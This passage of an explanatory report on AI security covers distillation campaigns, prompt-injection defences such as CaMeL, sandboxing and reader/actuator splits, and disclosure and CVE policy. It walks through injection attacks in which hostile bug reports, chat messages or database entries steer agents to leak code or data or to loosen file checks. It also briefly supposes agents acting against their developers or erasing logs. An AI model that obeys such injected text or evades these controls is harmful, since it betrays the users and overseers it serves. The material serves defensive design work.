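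In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six companies. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, many sent through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and the American developers compete with the companies they accuse.

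Each request in such a campaign may look legitimate, so providers have to look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the agencies' warning signs, including accounts that are busy day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately. The agencies suggest that providers quietly give suspected copiers altered answers or a weaker model. This makes the copied data less valuable, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers without knowing why.

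People trying to copy a model particularly want its hidden reasoning, the intermediate text it generates before its final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who extracted such reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model. Conventional defences for stored data would not have helped, because the operators did not break encryption or get into a database.

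Developers have since reported large improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that copiers obtained around 90 to 99% less data after new defences were introduced. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attacks recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the rate for reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

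Both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic can't count copying it doesn't detect. The defences also mainly protect hidden reasoning. In an internal OpenAI study, models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it, so hiding the exact reasoning should make copies worse. But customers pay for the final answers, and a provider can't hide those. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers also buy records of other people's conversations on legitimate accounts. A provider that checks every account and request for signs of copying would find nothing wrong with those conversations.

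## Which conventional controls still work?

Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore a hostile instruction, so official advice assumes that it sometimes won't. David C tells designers to rely mainly on safeguards that contain no language model and apply the same rule every time. To estimate the possible damage, he asks what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners likewise advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containing and reversing damage over efficiency. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

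By that standard, the photo company shouldn't let an agent edit its private code at all. If it wants to keep the triage agent anyway, it can limit the damage with controls that security staff already use for other software.

### Controls outside the model

Isolation means running the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which programs cannot reach the rest of the system. If customer photos are kept outside the sandbox, the agent's commands cannot read them, whatever the model requests. If the company has to load a model file in an unsafe format, doing so in a sandbox also keeps any malicious code in the file from reaching the rest of the system. But a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and the triage agent needs the private code there. Designers also have to check what each permitted command can do. For example, *find*, a common command for locating files,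 can also run other programs on the files it locates. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and recommends giving agents a tool that only searches.

Network restrictions let the sandbox contact only a short list of addresses, so the agent cannot send the private code directly to a stranger's server. But some permitted addresses accept data, so an agent that can reply on the public bug page can paste code into its reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which a hijacked coding agent writes the forbidden web request into the program it is editing. The request goes out later, from whichever computer runs that program.

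Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked credential can be used. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, and issuing those for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them. An access token that lasts ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. A ten-minute limit would not have stopped the intruder whose agent was taking data within five minutes. It also doesn't stop the stranger with the hostile bug report, who doesn't need to steal the token because the agent uses it for him.

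A credential broker is a separate program that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. To save a change, the agent sends it to the broker, which adds the access token, forwards the request to the repository and returns the result. The access token never enters the sandbox or the model's context, so no prompt can make the model reveal it, and a command that lists the environment variables no longer prints it. However, the broker is a privileged program that takes requests from a less trusted one, so it can become a confused deputy itself. If it forwards every request, an attacker who controls the agent can do everything the access token allows except keep a copy. The broker therefore needs rules, such as accepting changes to only one repository and refusing all deletions.

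Those rules are an example of a permission check, in which ordinary code compares each requested action with a policy before carrying it out. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that a central service make this decision again for every request, which would have prevented the outdated permissions in its customer support scenario. The check can't stop a harmful action that its policy allows. A rule can keep the triage agent out of the billing code, but repairing the crash and removing the check on uploaded files are both edits to the upload code, so a rule that lets the agent edit that code permits both.

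### Human approval and logs

A programmer who reads a code change can tell whether it repairs the program or sabotages it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends requiring human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as before an agent deletes important records. It also recommends that designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

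Approval works badly when people have to give it constantly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices in phone apps, and conclude that people who find requests annoying may stop reading them. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure how often people supervising agents approve harmful actions. The many "don't ask again" files on GitHub suggest that developers often prefer not to be asked, although some of those choices were probably sensible.

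The workload alone makes approving every command difficult. Suppose the triage agent handles 200 reports a day and runs ten commands for each. At ten seconds per command, a person would need more than five and a half hours to approve them all. If the agent instead proposes 20 code changes a day and a programmer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take three hours and twenty minutes, and she examines something she can judge. Even careful reviewers miss some attacks, because an agent can hide information in an email with characters that don't appear on the screen, or add a harmless-looking line of code that imports a malicious package.

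Logging doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but it lets staff find and reverse damage. The Five Eyes guidance advises running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Under those rules, the patching agent in the guidance's scenario could not have erased the firewall logs for a dishonest employee. Logs help less when the damage can't be reversed. The photo company can restore an earlier version of its upload code, but it can't take back private code that has already leaked.

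All these controls work for agents because they don't depend on how the model responds to a prompt. But only the human reviewer can tell whether a permitted action serves the company or the stranger. So designers have tried to keep the stranger's text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a small task in which an employee asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

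1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the text to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second, quarantined model, which receives the chat messages but has no tools. The interpreter stores its answer in a variable named *email*. The privileged model can refer to the variable in its program but never receives the address.
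4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values carries their tags too.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses the action.

The first three steps protect an agent in roughly the way a parameterised query protects a database. The privileged model finishes the program before any outside text arrives, so a hostile chat message cannot add a step that deletes files. But the message can still affect the variable's value, for example by causing the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

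The tags and policies are meant to catch this. A policy could block messages to any address the employee did not supply, but it would also block her legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same chat channel as the attacker's.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office software, and a set of attacks on them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's published code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. That result alone is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, but CaMeL's design also gives a reason to expect attacks that try to add a step to fail. The protection came with a large loss of usefulness, since CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a small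 share of attacks through.

Other tests found smaller losses. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. In another 22, the program it wrote did not accomplish the task, and its policies blocked at least 17 although there was no attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policies halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The loss evidently depends on the model and on how strict the policies are, so a company would have to measure it on its own tasks.

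In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without any policies, which isolates the effect of planning in advance. They used systems of several cooperating agents and five models. On tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result, when the program was already fixed, and better models write programs that handle more of these cases.

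On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit varied widely by model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones.

### Gaps in the design, and its successors

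Fixing the program in advance doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false facts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through screenshots and mouse clicks. The privileged model must plan for everything that might appear on the screen, so its programs average 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among the program's existing paths.

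CaMeL's tags can also miss information. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that starts by marking a customer as rich and removes the mark if her balance is small. If the balance is large, the line that removes the mark never runs, and the interpreter never tags the mark as secret. The program can then email the mark to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is large. This is a conventional mistake that computer scientists described decades ago, and programmers can fix it. Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents with a computer-checked proof that covers how such tags spread. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. A company still has to decide which actions its policies should forbid, because the proof covers only the tags.

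*CaMeLoT*, the system from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It can enforce a rule about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a test with seven unsafe programs, it rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The rules in the test were chosen to be hard for CaMeL to express.

Copying only CaMeL's policy check, while one model still does both the reading and the planning, may not reduce attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested something close to this on agents with a command line. It kept the idea of a policy based only on the user's request, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The check produced no measurable fall in successful attacks. This isn't evidence against the full design, but it suggests that much of CaMeL's protection comes from separating the two models.

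### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include CaMeL among six patterns for building agents. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table summarises how each pattern works and what an attacker can still achieve with hostile text.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
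|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before outside text arrives | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools handles each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
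| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools processes outside text | Change the values that the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the context once it has served its purpose | Influence the step before the deletion |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accountants. If one model reads all the files, instructions hidden in a hostile file can make it send other files as well. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and can answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice", so an attacker can at worst get the hostile file sent to the accountants.

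The patterns give strong protection because they prevent the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. An action selector that can only send customers a link to their last order, or point them to the settings page, is safe because it can do so little, but this also limits its usefulness. The researchers recommend combining patterns and building agents for particular applications. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of model.

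### Dropping to the privileges of the author

A simpler rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, two writers on software. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C recommends the rule and applies it to email, where a model that reads messages from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools. If P(a) is the set of things that person a may do, a model that has read text from a₁ to aₙ may do only what is in

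P(a₁) ∩ P(a₂) ∩ … ∩ P(aₙ).

The rule would have stopped the attack made through the hostile bug report. A stranger is allowed to file reports but not to change code, so a model that has read a stranger's report is not allowed to change code either.

It also forbids some useful work. One task that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is answering an email with the information its sender wants, based on the user's recent messages. Suppose the sender is a supplier who may write to the user but may not search her mailbox or send messages from her account. Once the assistant has read his email, it may not do either of those things, so it cannot answer him.

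The rule is strict here because the task lets an outsider's words determine what the assistant looks up in a private mailbox. A supplier who asks for a delivery date might also ask what his competitor charges. The user could avoid the problem by reading the email herself and telling the assistant to send the delivery date. A model that has never received the supplier's email can then do the search, and ordinary code can fill in his address, though she saves less time than she hoped. Alternatively, she could break the rule and check the draft before it goes out, provided ordinary code first strips any invisible characters.

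### The triage agent in two parts

If the rule were applied strictly, the triage agent could only label reports. The photo company can keep some of its repairs by splitting the agent in two. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating roles in this way and calls them Reader and Actuator. The safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding agents uses a quarantined model that passes on information only in a strict format.

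The first part, the reader, is a model that receives the public report. It has no tools or credentials, and all it can do is fill in a form:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Problem | crash, slow response, wrong display, photo refused, other |
| Part of the application | one of 12 names |
| File type | JPEG, PNG, HEIC, none |
| Length of file name | a whole number from 1 to 1,000 |
| Urgency | low, medium, high |

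Ordinary code rejects any form that contains a value that isn't allowed. For the crash in the upload code, a correct form would contain "crash", "upload", "JPEG", 300 and "high". The code then selects an instruction that the company's programmers wrote in advance and fills in the values. In this case, the instruction is to upload a JPEG with a 300-character name and, if the application crashes, propose a repair to the upload code. If the problem is "other", a person handles the report.

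The second part, the repair agent, receives this instruction but never the report, and works in a sandbox. The sandbox has no internet connection and holds a copy of the private code and the software libraries it needs. The access token and the cloud key stay with a broker, which accepts proposed changes only to the folder for the affected part of the application. A programmer reviews each proposal before it reaches customers.

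The form allows

5 × 12 × 4 × 1,000 × 3 = 720,000

different combinations, and without the length of the file name there are only 720. The company could test the repair agent on all 720, which would be unthinkable for free text. The stranger's passage about company policy cannot get through, because no field can hold a sentence. The form even gives some protection against a backdoor in the repair agent's model, since a reporter has no way to pass on a trigger phrase. An attacker who could plant the phrase in a software library would still have a way in.

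### What a hostile report can still achieve

The stranger can still lie, for example by writing that the application refuses his PNG photographs. The reader correctly enters "photo refused", "upload" and "PNG", and the repair agent receives an instruction to find out why the upload code refuses PNG files. Every value is valid and nobody has injected a command, but the claim is false. If the repair agent believes it, it may loosen the check on uploaded files, which is what the stranger wanted.

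The company can require proof of the fault before any repair. Ordinary code tests the upload with a PNG from the company's own collection, and the repair agent starts work only if the upload fails. A real PNG uploads normally, so the false report triggers no repair. This protection fails if the test uses the stranger's attachment, because he can attach a program disguised as a PNG. The application correctly refuses it, and the test seems to confirm his complaint. The company should therefore keep strangers' attachments out of the automatic tests and put the file check in a folder that the repair agent cannot change. It can also add a permanent test that uploads a disguised program and blocks any new version that accepts it.

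False reports can waste resources too. If each one occupies a test machine for ten minutes, a thousand take nearly 167 hours of machine time. A conventional limit on reports per account helps, though an attacker can open more accounts.

The company's programmers could also undo the protection by accident. They might find the form too restrictive and add a field in which the reader summarises the report for the repair agent. A hostile report could then influence the summary, which the repair agent would treat as part of the company's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this kind of failure with three agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. A hostile entry in the applicants' database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside email address. One agent fetched the data, and a second put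 the summary into its instruction to a third, which followed the hostile instruction and emailed the data out.

Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with an interpreter that keeps data from tools out of instructions. No attack in their benchmark then succeeded, and the share of tasks completed fell by about a further 3 percentage points on average. The photo company could use a similar channel for longer descriptions if the repair agent had its own quarantined model to read them.

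Without such a channel, the form excludes many honest reports. A user who writes that her photo turns green after she rotates it twice has described a real fault. But the form has no field for rotating twice, so her report goes to a programmer, as it did before the company had an agent.

### Filters and training

Filters, markers around outside text and further training all lower the chance that hostile text succeeds, without restricting what the agent can do. Some filters remove suspected instructions and pass on the rest of the text. Developers can also repeat the user's request after the outside text. Of the additional defences that *INFUSE* tested on command-line agents, only a model trained to resist hostile instructions measurably improved security.

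None of these methods offers a guarantee, and attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting their methods to them. David C advises companies to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who can explain how their products reduce it.

Combining the methods makes an attack harder. If a filter misses 10% of hostile texts and the model obeys 1% of those it receives, the combined success rate is

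0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%,

provided that the two fail independently. An attacker can search for a text that fools both, and the calculation then no longer applies.

Lower rates matter most for agents that a company can't divide into a reader and a repair agent. A general assistant that browses the web for its user must choose each step based on the last page it read, and neither a form nor a plan written in advance can cover every page. The company can choose a resistant model, withhold valuable credentials from the agent and require approval before payments.

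## Is model security a separate discipline?

The photo company's redesigned triage agent relies mainly on controls that security staff already use, such as a sandbox and a credential broker. But designing it also required knowing why the reader's form can't include a free-text summary, which a conventional security specialist may never have had to learn. The company could train its existing staff or set up a separate team for models. Governments, standards bodies and researchers face the same choice on a larger scale and disagree about it.

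### Three positions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue mainly that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. AI risks also become harder to separate from other risks as organisations build models into more of their work. An organisation with a single framework can apply practices it already has, such as incident response, to the whole system.

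In the same guidance, the agencies write that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, that standards for them are immature, and that rules designed for people don't always work for autonomous software. They recommend AI-specific practices as well as conventional ones.

Red teams imitate attackers to test a system's defences. Sinha and colleagues describe AI red-teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, which has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. Attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether or not it goes through a model. A system can also be insecure because of how its parts interact, even if each part is secure. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, would miss such a weakness.

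Others hold that AI systems differ fundamentally from software and that AI red teams should focus on the problems unique to these systems. Sinha and colleagues link this view to two proposals. Longpre and colleagues call for separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws, and Bucknall and Trager call for separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues also cite Julie Peterson, who argues, writing for the security company TrojAI, that treating AI red-teaming as part of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

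Developers' policies give this view some of its best support. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that problems with models are a poor fit for bug bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Some of the harms are also unfamiliar in cybersecurity. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting psychologists about damage to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists about help with weapons. An agent might also act against its developer's intentions, which would make the software itself the adversary, and the closest precedent for that in cybersecurity is the dishonest employee.

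### Flaws, skills and institutions

The dispute combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the flaws in models are new, whether finding and managing them takes new skills, and whether separate institutions should do that work.

Companies manage cryptography as part of ordinary security, even though breaking a cipher takes mathematics that few security specialists know. Conversely, a developer might want a separate office for complaints about harmful medical advice even if the underlying software involved nothing new, because doctors can judge those complaints better than programmers can.

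The Five Eyes agencies mostly address the question about institutions, and they accept that agents require some new skills. Sinha and colleagues also want joint institutions, but they are less consistent about the flaws. Much of their paper describes new ways that models fail, yet they answer their opponents by saying that AI and software vulnerabilities are not different in kind. Their reason is that attackers don't distinguish between the two. That is a good reason for one team to test both, but it doesn't show that the flaws are alike or that the same specialists can fix them.

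### What red teams do

The best evidence on skills comes from an earlier review, largely by the same researchers. They compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming and recorded which stages of a test each paper covered. None of the AI papers reported agreeing on goals and rules beforehand, scanning the system, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software. All of them described an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

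Part of this contrast comes from how the papers were sorted, since a paper about AI red-teaming will naturally describe an attack on AI. Published papers may also differ from the work commercial teams do for clients. Even so, the missing stages suggest that few AI red teams follow the routine cyber teams consider standard. Sinha and colleagues say this leads AI researchers to study unrealistic attacks, such as making a model produce forbidden information that anyone could find with a web search.

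Sinha and colleagues also describe a flaw that let researchers extract training data from a model. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Security specialists handle such cases through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone makes sure every affected company hears about a flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented the repeat. The case supports having a coordinator, but a separate centre for AI flaws could have passed on the warning just as well.

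### What counts as a successful attack

Companies also hire penetration testers, who try to break into a system and show what damage they could do. A tester usually shows success by reading protected data or taking control of a machine. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this standard misses some attacks on models. In a hypothetical example, an assistant sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert, so no analyst investigates it. The assistant has failed at its job even though the attacker never stole a password or broke into a server.

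Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose that testers count an attack as a penetration if it makes a model's behaviour violate an "operational objective", such as sorting alerts correctly. Stealing data or taking control of a machine would still count. To keep the definition from covering every mistake, they require a realistic route for the attacker, a stated assumption about the attacker's abilities, observable behaviour, and an objective that the behaviour violates. Since a model may respond differently each time, testers should also report how often the attack worked.

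Under the older standard, the first version of the triage agent might have passed, because the stranger who got it to remove the check on uploaded files never touched the access token or took over a machine. Under the new standard, the company would list "the application accepts only photographs" as an objective, and the tester would try to make the agent violate it.

The change is smaller than it sounds. Penetration testers already phone employees and try to talk them into breaking rules, so they are used to attacking by persuasion. They also agree with the client beforehand what the test will cover. The new definition makes that agreement more important, because people can easily disagree about whether an attack on an objective such as "trustworthy recommendations" succeeded. Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented example, which shows how the definition works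 but not whether testers who use it find more flaws.

### Schneier's comparison with cryptanalysis

A company that can't afford every kind of test needs to know where attackers are likely to get in. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compares research on attacking models with cryptanalysis, or code-breaking, in the 1990s. Academics found mathematical weaknesses in ciphers, but real attackers mostly bypassed the encryption by exploiting the software, computers and people around it. Even ciphers that academics considered broken often remained usable, because breaking into the computer was easier.

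Schneier expected most attacks on machine learning systems to follow the same pattern. Researchers had put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Schneier pointed out that somebody who hacked into the system could swap the two labels instead. An attacker who wants a model's weights can likewise copy the file from a poorly protected computer rather than reconstruct the model from thousands of its answers. Hawkins's scenarios, in which an attacker uses a stolen password to access all of a company's models, fit this prediction.

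He still thought companies should protect the models. An attack through a model's normal inputs uses the system as intended, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, and it may work against many targets at once. Strong encryption protects people partly by forcing attackers to break into computers one at a time, and he thought good machine learning security would do the same.

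The comparison works less well for agents. Schneier's examples are image classifiers, and an attacker often has an easier option than fooling one. But anyone can send the triage agent a bug report, so persuading the model may take less effort than finding a flaw in the company's network. Attackers choose the weakest link, which would then be the model. Schneier also expected the science to settle down as it had in cryptography, where engineers now have ciphers they trust, but nobody has a language model they can trust in the same way.

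We can't tell from public records which kind of attack is more common. Piao and colleagues note that AI incident databases rely heavily on news reports, while companies may fix technical flaws quietly and some attackers are never detected.

### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

The argument for separate institutions is strongest where conventional procedures depend on patching. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the developer privately, and the developer writes a fix before the details become public. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explained why this might not work for models.

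Their main reason was that fixes are expensive and incomplete. Developers therefore knowingly release vulnerable models. The winning entry in one competition to protect image classifiers reduced accuracy from 79% to 62%, and altered images still fooled the classifier more than half the time. When OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3, it decided against retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A defence can also make a different attack easier. For example, one that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may help them make a tank appear where there is none.

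Lohn and Hoffman expected flaws to vary between users as well, because a model that adapts to one person's face or voice may have weaknesses that no other copy has. They also thought published attacks on models tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory. For instance, a pattern painted on a missile launcher fails to hide it if the classifier recognises the launcher in a single frame of video.

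Lohn and Hoffman recommended adapting vulnerability disclosure rather than replacing it. They said researchers should warn users as well as developers, and suggest ways to reduce the risk when no patch exists. Researchers should also publish more working attacks so that users can test their own systems. Lohn and Hoffman were concerned about a British policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design". The rationale for the policy was that fixing one flaw wouldn't make such software secure. If governments applied that reasoning to models, users might never learn about most of the risks.

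The advice to look beyond patches has held up well, but publishing working attacks is riskier now than in 2022, because attackers can often reuse the same attack against several models. Many companies also use the same hosted model, so they share its flaws. The developer can retrain or replace that model for all its customers at once, which gives it more responsibility than Lohn and Hoffman expected.

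### What developers pay for

Piao and colleagues examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handled reports of flaws up to August 2025. They found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
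|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that violate a familiar security goal. If an attacker uses prompt injection to read another customer's files, it matters little to that customer that the attack involved a model. Jailbreaking is different because the user is normally the attacker. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, and partly because a complete fix may be impossible.

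Bounties followed a similar pattern. Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaws.

Some developers keep separate reporting channels. Google has a programme for reports of abuse, and Anthropic has offered bounties for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. Another eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, took unpaid reports about models through forms or email addresses outside their bounty programmes. This practice supports dividing the work by type of harm, with data theft going to the security team and dangerous or offensive answers going elsewhere.

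Piao and colleagues found that 82% of companies had no specific rules for AI, and suggest that most consider their existing policies sufficient. The 82% overstates support for that view because it includes 96 companies that had no reporting channel at all. Of the 168 that had one, 120 (71%) did not mention AI. These companies may have thought their general rules were enough, or they may never have considered the question. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

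Companies may also need separate channels because bug bounties leave out much of the harm that people report. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents in the study, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least record these problems through a dedicated safety channel, though they don't propose adding them to bug bounties.

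### Should a model have its own entry in the CVE list?

Security staff refer to known flaws by their numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. If a scanner reports one of these numbers, staff can look up which versions of a program have the flaw and install the patch.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to flaws in models. A CVE entry is useful when it identifies a particular weakness that somebody can fix, but almost any model will respond to adversarial examples or reveal some of its training data, so an entry for each model would only repeat the same information. According to NVIDIA, the fault usually lies in the application that gives strangers unrestricted access to the model, just as SQL injection is the fault of the application rather than the database. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for weights with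 a deliberate backdoor, because users can identify the specific file and stop using it.

The comparison with SQL injection is imperfect because programmers have no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent prompt injection. Models also differ greatly in how well they resist it, and one of NVIDIA's own open-weight models did far worse than the best model in Gray Swan's comparison. Customers choosing a model would want to know about such differences, but a CVE number would be a poor way to tell them because it records that a flaw exists, not how often an attack works.

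The CVE Program, which maintains a public list of security flaws, has found it difficult to decide which AI flaws should receive numbers. In early 2025 it reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of its AI working group on the question (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group's view is that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

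Actual entries fit that view. The related Common Weakness Enumeration, which classifies types of flaw, has a category for applications that don't separate users' text from the developer's instructions in their prompts. One example in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* is a flaw in the code-management service GitLab that let attackers use prompt injection to obtain the contents of private issues. The entry names GitLab as the faulty product and lists the versions that fix the flaw. In late 2026, the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, linked only 29 vulnerabilities to this category.

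That number is too small to be a good measure of how common prompt injection is. Many flaws never get an entry, and whoever writes one can file it under another category. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of several AI agents just to sort entries into attacks on models, flaws in the AI supply chain and flaws unrelated to AI. The GitLab entry shows that the existing list can handle prompt injection when an application has something to patch, but the list has no good place for a weakness that remains in the model after the patch.

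### What standards require

Standards bodies have mostly added AI threats to existing security rules. NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular use. In its concept paper, quoted in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025), NIST says that AI brings risks "distinct from traditional software" but that organisations can address them with "familiar SP 800-53 controls". It intends organisations to use the overlays alongside their existing cybersecurity programmes.

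The planned overlays cover assistants based on language models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. Progress has been slow. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and planned to release a public draft of the first overlay by the end of September 2026. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still offered only the concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive models. NIST had renamed the project because an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but the project still drew on the same controls.

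ETSI, a European standards organisation, has gone further towards separate rules. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements specifically for AI models and systems, from design to retirement. The standard is finished but voluntary. Many of its requirements are conventional, such as keeping an inventory of assets, but it also includes measures against threats like data poisoning.

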